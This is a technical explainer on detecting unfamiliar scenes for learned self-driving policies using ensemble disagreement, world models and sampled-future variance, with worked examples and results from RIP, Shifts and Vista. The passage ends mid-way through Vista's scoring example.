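# Detecting unfamiliar scenes for learned driving policies with generative models of the future, and what it would take to certify them

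## Learned driving policies, unfamiliar scenes and two kinds of uncertainty

A learned driving policy is a neural network, trained on driving data, that maps a car's sensor input to a planned path or to steering and speed. Earlier automated cars split this work between separate programs for perception, prediction and planning, which engineers connected with hand-written rules. A learned policy does most or all of it in one network. It tends to drive well where the road resembles its training data, but elsewhere it may steer badly, and its output may look no different from when it is driving well.

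An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, scene is one unlike those in a model's training data. One proposed safeguard against such scenes adds a second network alongside the driving policy. This network, called a generative future model or world model, produces possible futures from the recent past. Sampling variance is how widely one model's futures spread for the same input. Ensemble disagreement is how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ. Surprise is how much a predicted future differs from what the sensors then record. A monitor turns a measure like these into an alarm while the car drives. The car then stops following its policy and uses a fallback, which is to slow down, stop or ask a remote human for help.

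Learned driving policies already carry passengers. Wayve, a London company that builds them, has launched supervised rides in the city with Uber, which it describes as the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service (Wayve, 2026). In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, asked, "how do you deal with things you haven't seen before?" His answer was deep learning, which he thinks can produce a system general enough to cope. A monitor is a safeguard for cases where the system is not general enough.

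### How imitation produces a policy, and why the policy gives no warning

The simplest way to produce a policy is imitation. Engineers record the sensor input and the path the human driver then took, and a training program adjusts the network's weights until its paths are close to the driver's. If o is the sensor input at a recorded moment, a is the path the driver took and π(o) is the path the network returns, then training in its most basic form minimizes the average of (π(o) − a)² over all recorded moments.

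KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives a complete open recipe for a driving policy with 68 million parameters. The policy receives the front camera's current image and the one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. Its developers trained it on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, using one machine with eight graphics processors. It learned only by imitating human drivers, with no practice in a simulator.

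When a road forks, training a network to minimise squared error can teach it a path that no driver took. Suppose half the recorded drivers went 3 metres to the left of the centre line and half went 3 metres to the right. A network that always predicts "left" is exactly right half the time and 6 metres off the other half, so its average squared error is 18. A network that predicts 0, straight at the divider, is always 3 metres off, so its average is only 9 and training favours it. KE:SAI's developers avoid this with a planner that can, in principle, learn the whole distribution of human paths. The planner then draws a single path from that distribution, so the car follows one branch.

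Neither kind of planner learns to flag an unfamiliar scene, because the training data pair each scene with a human path and never with the label "this scene is new". The network returns a path for any array of pixel values, including one from a lens covered in mud. The loss constrains that path only at the recorded scenes; elsewhere, the path depends on how the network extrapolates. A planner that draws paths from a distribution also offers a spread that someone could inspect. But training fitted that spread to the same recorded scenes, so in a scene unlike any of them it can be narrow even though the data don't justify it.

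A policy can also fail in scenes that look ordinary. KE:SAI's developers describe the copycat problem. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so the car's present speed explains most of its future speed. A network that relies on this shortcut keeps going when the car ahead slows, then brakes too late. The developers found a similar shortcut in the route points, which a policy will follow even when a point lies off the road. They therefore train the network in stages. It first learns perception without speed or route, then learns to drive with the speed alone, and receives route points only in the last stage, where each point is deleted 91% of the time. This matters for monitoring because a policy that relies on a shortcut produces smooth, orderly plans until the shortcut stops working.

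### What generative future models predict, and what companies use them for

A generative future model produces possible future observations or trajectories from the recent past, often for a given action by the car. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* defines a world model more broadly, as a system that builds a working representation of an environment to predict how it changes in response to action. Marketing departments use the term even more broadly, to include video generators and virtual spaces that a user can walk through.

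The prediction may consist of pixels, latents or trajectories. Predicted video is easy for a person to check, but a large share of its pixels show foliage, sky and road surface, so two predicted videos may differ only in how the leaves move. Latents, a model's compressed internal representation of a scene, leave out much of that clutter, but the distance between two latents has no obvious unit. Trajectories are the future positions of the car or of other road users. Their spread is measured in metres, but a trajectory forecast misses anything that does not change the forecast positions. KE:SAI's planner, which draws possible paths for the car, is a small generative model of trajectories.

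In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues describe Wayve's model of the same name, which generates driving video. An encoder first compresses the footage from each camera into latents, reducing 24 frames of 448 by 960 pixels to a block with 384 times fewer numbers. A network of 8.4 billion parameters then predicts later latents from earlier ones. It takes into account the car's speed and the curvature of its path and, optionally, the weather, the country, the lane layout and the positions of other road users. A decoder turns the predicted latents back into video for up to five cameras at once.

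The developers mix the true future latents with random noise and train the predictor to estimate the difference between the latents and the noise. To generate a future, the predictor starts from noise and gradually turns it into clean latents. Different noise produces a different future from the same past, so researchers can measure sampling variance with a single model, as later experiments with the video model Vista do.

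Russell and colleagues describe two offline uses for GAIA-2. It can generate synthetic scenes, both common and rare, for training driving systems, and it can be used to test those systems in safe, repeatable conditions. Its successor, GAIA-3, is aimed more at testing. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, was pre-trained on ten times more data, and can generate safety-critical variations of a scene and show the same scene through a different vehicle's cameras. According to Wayve, early studies found that simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely match results on real roads and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to establish whether such models are suitable for safety evaluation,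 so the company apparently considers that question open.

Other companies describe similar work. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi operator, presents its world model as a way to prepare its driving software for rare situations before its cars encounter them. The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with it. In KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Pony.ai's chief technology officer describes the world model as the system that trains the model in the car. The blogger kashyap7x writes in *World Modeling for Physical AI* that NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo all aim to train policies in a simulation that reacts to the policy's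 actions.

Baidu gives the most concrete reason for the effort. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the head of its world model team says each new software version involves more than 700,000 km of road testing with a human safety operator. Replaying old recordings is cheaper, but the other cars in a recording cannot respond if the new software drives differently, for example by changing lanes a second earlier, and the test is worthless from that point on. Baidu's chief research architect, Wang Liang, therefore calls the company's Apollo World, which tests software before release, an "examiner verifying the safety of driverless driving".

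None of these companies claims in these statements to run a world model in the car as a monitor that raises an alarm. A manufacturer could be doing so without announcing it, but the public record of industrial use, now fairly large, contains no evidence that the safeguard works.

Moving such a model from the data centre to the car would also be difficult. GAIA-2's predictor alone has more than 120 times as many parameters as KE:SAI's entire policy. Smaller models that predict latents without generating images are faster. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) used one to choose between candidate paths, and after a hundredfold speed-up it needed 0.8 seconds to predict eight frames for each of 256 candidates. A car at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time. A monitor would have fewer paths to examine, perhaps only the one the policy has chosen, but it might need several models or many sampled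 futures for that path.

The two jobs also have different requirements. A simulator needs to generate realistic futures, and an engineer can throw away a bad one. A monitor has to produce, in real time, a score that rises when the policy is in a situation it can't handle. Stanford HAI finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment. Even a convincing benchmark of realism would not test whether the monitor is useful.

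### Four meanings of "unfamiliar", and how danger differs from all of them

"Unfamiliar" covers several different situations, and a monitor that detects one may miss another. The simplest is a strange object, such as Waymo's elephant. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Knoll, Rottmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the appearance of new objects semantic shift. It distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which conditions such as the lighting change but the objects stay the same. A standard example is a network trained only on daylight driving at night, when a stop sign has the same meaning but produces different pixels.

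A scene can also be unfamiliar because it combines ordinary things in an unusual way. Baidu's engineers describe a couple who were arguing and suddenly lay down in the car's blind spot. People and roads are familiar, but people lying on a road beside a car are not. Construction sites produce milder examples every day. According to a Chinese-language column, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in late June 2026 because some might drive at speed into a closed construction zone on a fast road, either because they failed to recognise it or because they gave priority to avoiding some other risk. In May it had recalled about 3,800 over flooded stretches of road. The columnist argues that a situation covered in training can combine with a particular speed, traffic flow and temporary sign to cause a failure that nobody had listed. A monitor that checks for odd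 objects one at a time would find nothing unusual in such a scene.

A sensor fault is different again, because the road may be normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred camera images, mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a software module that expects Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit. The right response to these faults is often a repair, and more data on rare road events would not help.

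Lastly, the car may have left its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers write down the limits of this domain, but nobody has defined the limits of the training data. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how the two can differ. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few images to learn it. Even with adequate images, a network may fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. Conditions can also be familiar to the policy but outside its domain, as heavy rain would be if it appeared in the training data but the manufacturer had approved the system only for dry roads. In that case, a rain sensor would be a better safeguard than any generative model.

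Using a separate model as the monitor creates another problem, because it measures how unfamiliar a scene is to itself rather than to the policy. Waymo values Genie 3 because its pre-training on a vast range of videos lets it depict situations that the fleet has never encountered. A monitor built on such a model might predict an elephant's walk fairly well and report nothing unusual, even though the policy had never seen an elephant. A monitor trained on exactly the same data as the policy avoids this mismatch, but is a weaker model of the world.

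An unfamiliar scene is not necessarily dangerous. An elephant in a field beside the road is unfamiliar but harmless. A child who darts into the road is dangerous, but a well-prepared policy will have plenty of such cases in its training data. The late-braking copycat policy shows that a policy can fail even in a familiar scene. Hodge and colleagues want out-of-distribution detection to identify anomalous inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs such as a bad plan. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A regulator presumably cares most about bad plans, but strange inputs are much easier to collect for an experiment.

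### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the world itself, such as which way another car will turn, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and relevant training data would reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty has much to do with unfamiliarity, because a busy junction remains unpredictable even after a policy has crossed it ten thousand times.

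The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model receives as input. If a policy has no route information, its uncertainty about which way to turn at a fork is aleatoric, since another thousand hours of drivers going left and right will not show where this passenger is going. If the policy is also given route points, that uncertainty disappears. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only in the sense that more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

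With several models, the law of total variance separates the two kinds, at least on paper. Let each model predict a distribution for some quantity, say the car's sideways position in two seconds. Then:

total variance = mean over models of the variance within each + variance over models of their means

With M models, where model m has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, this becomes:

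total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

If model m's prediction has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², its average square is σₘ² + μₘ², so the pooled average square is the mean of the σₘ² plus the mean of the μₘ². Subtracting the square of the pooled mean, μ̄², gives the pooled variance, which is the mean of the σₘ² plus the variance of the μₘ. The first term, the variance within models, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the variance between models, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

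At the fork, drivers go 3 metres left or 3 metres right with equal chance. Three models that have learned this correctly each predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 9 square metres. Because their means are the same, the variance between the means is 0. In an unfamiliar scene, the models might instead predict means of −3, 0 and +3 metres, each with a variance of only 0.25 square metres. The average within-model variance is then 0.25 square metres, and the variance between the means is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 square metres.

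| Scene | Means of the three models (m) | Within (m²) | Between (m²) | Total (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fork | 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar scene, models disagree | −3, 0, +3 | 0.25 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Unfamiliar scene, models share a mistake | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A monitor that used total variance would rate the familiar fork as less familiar than the unfamiliar scene, scoring them 9 and 6.25 respectively. Treating the three models as a sample from a larger population changes the divisor from three to two and raises the unfamiliar scene's score to 9.25, which is too close to 9 to be much more useful. The between-model term alone ranks the two scenes correctly. Drawing many futures from only one model gives no between-model term, so in the unfamiliar scene the variance would be 0.25 and the predictions would appear quite certain, whichever model was used.

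The case in the last row of the table should worry an engineer. Three models with the same architecture and data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and then neither term indicates the error. Ensemble disagreement can reveal ignorance only where the models' errors differ, so its usefulness depends largely on how different the models are. Robust Imitative Planning, an early driving experiment with an ensemble, relied on separate training runs to make them differ.

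The decomposition can also fail in the other direction. Suppose each of the three models has learned the fork correctly, but the monitor saves time by comparing only one path drawn from each. By chance, two may go left and one right. The variance of −3, −3 and +3 is 8, which is higher than the between-model variance in the unfamiliar scene, so the monitor reports epistemic uncertainty when there is only a choice of roads. Planners that commit to one branch are otherwise an improvement, but they make this error more likely. The within-model term may also be wrong, because it equals the true aleatoric uncertainty only if the model has learned the right distribution, and there is little reason to suppose it has in an unfamiliar scene.

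### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor gives each scene a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A miss is an unfamiliar or dangerous scene that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers can compare monitors without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case (a scene that should be flagged) above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases.

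For example, a test might have 20 unfamiliar scenes and 100 familiar ones. Of the unfamiliar scenes, the monitor gives 15 a score of 9, four a score of 5 and one a score of 1. Of the familiar scenes, 30 score 7 and 70 score 2. With an alarm at any score of 8 or higher, the monitor raises no false alarms but misses five unfamiliar scenes. With the threshold lowered to 5, it catches 19 of the 20 unfamiliar scenes, which is the required 95%, but it also flags 30 of the 100 familiar scenes, so FPR95 is 30%.

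AUROC is the fraction of the 2,000 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar scene in which the unfamiliar scene scores higher. The 15 highest-scoring unfamiliar scenes score higher than all 100 familiar ones, which gives 1,500 pairs. The four with a score of 5 each score higher than 70 familiar scenes, which adds 280, and the last scores higher than none. AUROC is therefore 1,780/2,000, or 0.89. The monitor reaches this respectable-looking figure even though it interrupts three in ten familiar scenes when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

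On the road, a larger share of alarms is false because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If they make up one scene in 1,000, then among 100,000 scenes the monitor catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags 29,970 of the others, so about one alarm in 300 is genuine. AUROC and FPR95 do not change when unfamiliar scenes become rarer. This makes experiments easier to compare, but it is misleading when deciding what the car should do at each alarm. If the fallback is to stop in traffic, false alarms are themselves dangerous.

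Both figures also depend on what the experimenters counted as a positive case, which may be a scene with a strange object, a scene from a city missing from the training data, or a moment just before the policy crashed. A monitor can score 0.95 on strange objects but close to 0.5 on crashes if the policy mostly crashes in ordinary traffic.

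## Robust Imitative Planning: disagreement between separately trained models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used ensemble disagreement to look for a score that rises before a crash. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), trains several generative models of a driver's future path and compares the likelihood each assigns to the same plan. A wide spread in these likelihoods suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. RIP also uses them to choose the car's path.

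### From recorded drives to a warning

Each model learns a probability density over paths. Let x be the sensor input and let y = (s₁, …, s_T) be a plan, meaning the positions the car would occupy at successive moments. A model with weights θ gives this plan the density

q(y | x; θ) = ∏ₜ N(sₜ; μₜ, Σₜ)

where N is a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ of each position from the sensor input and the positions before it. One normal distribution cannot represent a fork in the road, but a chain of them can, because once the first positions lean left, the network can predict later ones further to the left. Training adjusts θ to make the average of log q over the recorded paths as high as possible. A high log q therefore means that, according to this model, an expert driver might well have taken the plan.

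RIP trains K of these models, a group that researchers call a deep ensemble. The models have the same architecture but start from different random weights, and in the published algorithm each learns from its own random resample of the recordings. For a plan y, the warning signal is the variance of the K log-densities:

u(y) = (1/K) Σₖ (log q(y | x; θₖ) − L(y))²

where L(y) is the average of the K log-densities.

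The between-model variance introduced earlier compares the models' mean predictions, whereas in RIP every model scores the same plan. At a familiar fork, three models that have learned both branches give a left turn the same density, so u is 0. RIP thus avoids the false alarms that come from comparing a single path drawn from each model.

In the earlier example of an unfamiliar scene, three models predicted sideways positions of −3, 0 and +3 metres, each with a variance of 0.25. For a plan that goes straight on, the outer two models give a log-density 18 lower than the middle one does, and u is 72. But u depends heavily on the variance of each prediction. If the means stayed the same and each variance were 9, the gap would shrink to 0.5 and u would fall to about 0.06. RIP's signal can therefore almost vanish in a scene where every model's prediction has a high variance.

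### Choosing a plan when the models disagree

A car that has detected an unfamiliar scene still has to go somewhere. Filos and colleagues propose two ways to combine the models' scores. The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest, and the average rule chooses the plan with the highest mean score:

worst case: y* = argmax over y of minₖ log q(y | x; θₖ)

average: y* = argmax over y of (1/K) Σₖ log q(y | x; θₖ)

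When the navigation system supplies a goal, the planner adds a term that rewards plans ending near it. The planner then improves a candidate plan in small steps, following the gradient of the combined score. Choosing from a fixed library of 64 typical paths was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it failed in the unfamiliar scenes RIP was designed for.

Suppose a car trained on ordinary crossroads meets its first roundabout. Plan A drives straight on, and plan B slows and bears right. The three models might give these log-densities:

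| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| B: slow and bear right | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.33 | −6 | 0.22 |

The average rule chooses A because two models assign it a high likelihood. The worst-case rule chooses B because no model assigns it a very low likelihood. The worst-case rule prevents a crash if model 3 is the only one that accounts for the central island, but it makes the car needlessly cautious if model 3 is just a bad model.

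The average rule is also fairly pessimistic, because it averages logarithms. If model 3 gave plan A a score of −30, the plan's average would fall to −10.67 and both rules would choose B. One very low score is enough to reject a plan under either rule, which may be why the two performed similarly in the experiments.

The choice of plan also affects the alarm. With a threshold of 10, plan A would trigger it and plan B would not. A worst-case planner tends to avoid plans to which one model assigns a very low probability, so its choice can keep the alarm from triggering in an unfamiliar scene. This is harmless if plan B is safe, but a safety engineer who reads the log afterwards cannot take a low u as evidence that the scene was familiar.

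### Tests on nuScenes and CARNOVEL

The first test used nuScenes, a public collection of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Filos and colleagues measured the average distance between each method's forecast and the car's recorded path. In Boston the error was 3.64 metres for a single density model, 3.39 for RIP's average rule and 3.29 for its worst-case rule. Three published forecasters had errors of 3.87 to 4.13 metres, but those figures came from the original papers and are identical for both cities, so the comparison is rough. The researchers had no control over which scenes went into the training set, so they could not make the test scenes unfamiliar. The nuScenes result is therefore evidence that RIP improves forecasting, but not that it can detect unfamiliar scenes.

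CARNOVEL, a benchmark built for this work in the driving simulator CARLA, tests policies in unfamiliar scenes. Every policy learned from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. It then had to drive 27 routes, ten times each, through abnormal turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

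The researchers compared RIP with four outside baselines. Conditional imitation learning predicts a path from the sensor data and a command such as "turn left". Learning by Cheating trains a camera-based policy to copy a teacher that has access to the simulator's internal state, and the teacher itself is the third baseline. The fourth, the deep imitative model, is a single density model of the kind RIP uses. The researchers also tested a best-case version of RIP, which scores each plan by the highest likelihood that any of its models assigns to it. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column averages them, weighted by the number of routes.

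| Method | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town | All 270 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 32 |
| Learning by Cheating | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Its teacher | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 | 28 |
| Deep imitative model | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 | 53 |
| RIP, best case | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 | 51 |
| RIP, average | 84 | 97.5 | 38 | 65 | 70 |
| RIP, worst case | 87 | 87.5 | 42 | 63 | 69 |

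The best-case version of RIP uses the same ensemble as the other two versions but did no better than a single model, so their improvement came from giving weight to the models that scored a plan poorly. Overall, the worst-case rule had no advantage over the average rule.

Filos and colleagues summarise RIP's improvement with a success rate of 97.5%, but that figure is for the average rule on hills, the easiest of the four groups for RIP. On roundabouts, even the worst-case rule failed in 58% of trials. Some of the other gains are uncertain. On abnormal turns, the worst-case rule scored 87% with a standard error of 14 points, against 74% with a standard error of 11 points for the deep imitative model. On roundabouts, Learning by Cheating had fewer infractions per kilometre than the worst-case rule (3.70 against 4.32 in the units of the results table), although it rarely completed a route cleanly.

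To test whether disagreement could predict failure, the researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in that time, which is enough to stop. They report that RIP's variance was a useful detector, whereas the log-likelihood from the single deep imitative model was not. They plot the difference but do not quantify it in the text. The result supports the idea that disagreement can help predict crashes, but a manufacturer could not derive a miss rate or a false-alarm rate from it. All the crashes happened in one simulator, after training in one town.

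### Asking an expert for help

The adaptive version, AdaRIP, has a fallback for scenes where the planner can't find a good path. At each step it computes u, the disagreement between the models about the chosen plan. If u exceeds a threshold, the system asks an expert what to do, follows the expert's path, stores the example and updates its models. The researchers set the threshold on held-out data to give a chosen miss rate. If the check catches an unfamiliar scene, the expert deals with the immediate danger, and the new example reduces epistemic uncertainty in similar scenes later.

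On the CARNOVEL tasks where plain RIP did worst, the success rate rose as AdaRIP collected more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues also show examples in which plain RIP detected an unfamiliar scene but failed to recover, while AdaRIP learned to drive through it. This suggests that RIP may detect unfamiliar scenes more reliably than it recovers from them, and that it makes sense to have different parts of a system handle detection and recovery.

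The expert in these experiments was again the simulator's autopilot, which is always available, whereas a human passenger or remote operator would need time to understand the scene. The researchers acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Because AdaRIP changes the models during the drive, the software running at the end of a trip differs from the software engineers tested beforehand. AdaRIP also never queries the expert when the models agree on a bad plan.

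### When all the models are wrong together

In the roundabout example, if model 3 had also given plan A a score of −1, the variance would be 0 and both rules would choose plan A, which drives straight over the island. The main objection to using ensemble disagreement as a safeguard is that the models can share mistakes like this.

Suppose each of three models has a one-in-ten chance of missing a hazard. If the misses are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if every model trained in the same town misses the same 5% of hazards, adding more of these models can't bring the miss rate below 5%. Nobody knows what share of hazards on real roads all the models would miss, and engineers can't estimate it from familiar scenes, where the models agree because they are right.

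The most direct evidence comes from image classification. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on photographs from 200 categories and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. Averaged over the nine sets, FPR95 was 79% for disagreement between the networks and 62% for the entropy of a single network, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the categories. Disagreement was therefore worse at detecting unfamiliar images, even though it required five networks instead of one.

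Their explanation matches the weakness in RIP's formula. Each network tended to make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar images, and predictions that are all uncertain can't disagree strongly. Disagreement worked best on images that other researchers had selected because a network classified them confidently but wrongly. It may therefore be most useful when individual models are overconfident, which is a real danger for driving policies, but it can miss scenes where the models' predictions are uncertain.

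Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* Once they accounted for how uncertain the individual networks were, disagreement between them was not directly responsible for the ensemble's higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data. A larger single network could provide the same benefits as an ensemble. Neither result establishes what happens in driving, because a network that chooses among categories differs from one that predicts a path. But the two results do undermine the general assumption that models disagree more as data become less familiar.

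One response is to make the models more diverse. But according to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), work from 2023 found that adding a training penalty for agreement can harm ensembles of large networks. The penalty pushes the models to disagree even where they are all correct, which makes the individual models worse. Different sensors or training data from different cities might produce more useful diversity, but they would cost far more than a new random seed.

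Another way to address shared errors is to replace the ensemble with a different approximation of the model's uncertainty. Filos and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to obtain many slightly different predictions. These predictions all come from the same trained weights, so there is little reason to expect fewer shared errors. They also mention a softer version of the worst-case rule, which uses the group of models that rate a plan lowest instead of only the single lowest. This protects the planner when one model wrongly rates a plan too low, but not when all the models make the same mistake.

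A better-supported alternative, from Xia and Bouganis, is to keep the ensemble but ignore the disagreement. They computed a warning score for each of the five networks and averaged the scores, so that the networks' detection errors partly cancelled out. With their best score, FPR95 fell to 43%, which is much better than 79% but still far too high for an alarm that stops a car.

### How RIP performed on the Shifts data

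RIP soon became a standard baseline. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares against it as one of two state-of-the-art methods, and *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) reuses CARNOVEL. The most demanding later test used real-road recordings. In *Shifts* (2021), Malinin, Band and colleagues published 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The task was to observe other vehicles for five seconds and predict their movements over the next five.

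The models learned from 388,406 scenes recorded in Moscow without rain or snow. The final test mixed 26,865 similar scenes with 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain, sleet or snow. Malinin and colleagues adapted RIP to this task and tested it with two kinds of network, with one, three or five models, and with and without dropout. An ensemble of five made better forecasts than a single model. With the better-performing network, it reduced the average error in unfamiliar scenes from 1.41 to 1.30 metres.

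RIP was close to useless at detecting unfamiliar scenes. On the final test, AUROC was 52.8% for a single model of the better kind and 52.1% for an ensemble of five. Across all variants and both test sets, it ranged from 46.7% to 54.5%. Yet the unfamiliar scenes were harder, since the five-model ensemble's error was about a quarter higher in the new cities than in Moscow.

This is weaker evidence against ensemble disagreement than it may seem. For their alarm, Malinin and colleagues averaged the models' scores for the best few trajectories, or subtracted one standard deviation from that average, and reversed the sign, rather than using the variance u. Their score mostly reflects the likelihood the models assign to their own forecasts, and it can be computed even for a single model, where there can be no disagreement. They suggest that it failed because aleatoric uncertainty was high everywhere.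 For example, a car that may turn either way is as hard to predict in Moscow as in Tel Aviv.

The labels may also have contributed. The networks received a map-like view of lanes and moving objects rather than camera images, so snow could affect the input only by changing how people drove. Many scenes from Ann Arbor may have looked ordinary in that form.

The same scores were much better at identifying bad forecasts. Malinin and colleagues measured this by replacing forecasts with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and averaging the remaining error over the whole process. A random order would give half the original error, or about 33 on their scale. The five-model ensemble achieved 10.6. RIP could therefore flag forecasts that were likely to be wrong without being able to detect that the car was in a new city. Flagging bad forecasts is arguably more useful for deciding whether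 to trust a plan, but it doesn't show that the monitor would detect a scene outside its training data.

Another part of *Shifts* shows that disagreement between models can detect unfamiliar data in a real task. Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees to forecast weather and tested them on later dates and different climates. The variance between the models' means detected the unfamiliar data with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 66% for total variance, though total variance was slightly better at finding errors. Separating disagreement from total variance can therefore be useful, but results from tree models on tables of weather data are poor evidence that it will help neural networks that drive.

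### What recent work uses instead

Uncertainty is still an active area of research in trajectory prediction, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025). Ensembles are now one option among several. Evidential methods train a single network to estimate its own uncertainty. Other methods model the distribution of familiar scenes in latent space, using a mixture of normal distributions or a diffusion model, and flag a scene if its latent representation falls where familiar scenes are rare.

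De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use a signal that needs neither an ensemble nor the true future. They split the path a vehicle has already driven into two halves and train an additional network to predict the second half from the first. Since the sensors have recorded both halves, the system can calculate the error L immediately. The alarm score is the size of the gradient of L with respect to h, the input to the network's last layer:

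S = ‖∇ₕ L‖₂

The score measures how sensitive the error is to small changes in the network's internal representation of the scene. On the *Shifts* data it reached an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for a mixture model in latent space, 50.9% to 52.8% for RIP, and 51% for the error L itself. The unfamiliar scenes were therefore at least partly detectable, although RIP's score missed them. Still, in 29% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, the new method gives the familiar scene the higher score.

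De Vita and colleagues also tested the score as a crash warning in a simple traffic simulator, with 1,000 safe and 1,000 collision episodes for each type of road. One second before impact, AUROC was 96% at intersections and roundabouts and nearly 100% when merging, where all the rival methods also scored above 99%. The calculation took 3 to 4 milliseconds, easily fast enough to run in a car. But at 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in one second, which leaves room for little more than hard braking. Filos and colleagues examined a much longer warning of four seconds.

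The method behaved less predictably on Argoverse, another collection of real vehicle paths. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and used them as the unfamiliar cases. AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar paths often had lower scores than the familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data. If unfamiliar scenes can score either higher or lower than familiar ones, an engineer has to find out which before setting a threshold, and that requires examples of the unfamiliar scenes the alarm is supposed to catch.

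## Vista: variance between futures sampled from one video model

RIP compares separately trained models, which takes a lot of computing when each model has to generate video. Training the driving video model Vista took 128 graphics processors for about eight days, then eight processors for about ten more days, and an ensemble of five would take five times as much computing. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead draws several futures from one model and measures how much they differ. This is probably the most direct test of sampling variance in a driving video model. Gao, Yang and colleagues designed the score to rate planned actions, but an engineer could also use it to trigger an alarm when the futures differ too much.

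### From camera frames and an action to a score

Vista is adapted from Stable Video Diffusion, a public model that turns a picture into a short video. Vista's developers trained it on about 1,735 hours of driving footage from YouTube and on the much smaller nuScenes collection, which supplied the recorded actions. The model starts from up to three consecutive camera frames. The first shows the positions of other road users, the second adds information about their speed, and the third about their acceleration. A user can specify the car's next action as steering angles and speeds, a path in metres, a destination point in the image, or a command such as "turn left".

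Like GAIA-2, Vista generates a future by turning random noise into clean latents. Each clip has 25 frames and lasts 2.5 seconds. The network's input contains clean latents for the past frames and noise for all later frames. The network removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by the past frames and the action.

To score an action, Gao and colleagues repeat this M times with fresh noise each time. Let zₘ(i) be the i-th of the N numbers in the m-th latent video, and let z̄(i) be its average over the M futures. The variance of that number is

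v(i) = (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ (zₘ(i) − z̄(i))²

and the score R of an action in a scene is

R = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ v(i))

Suppose M is 3 and the latent video has only four numbers. Two planned paths, A and B, might give these futures:

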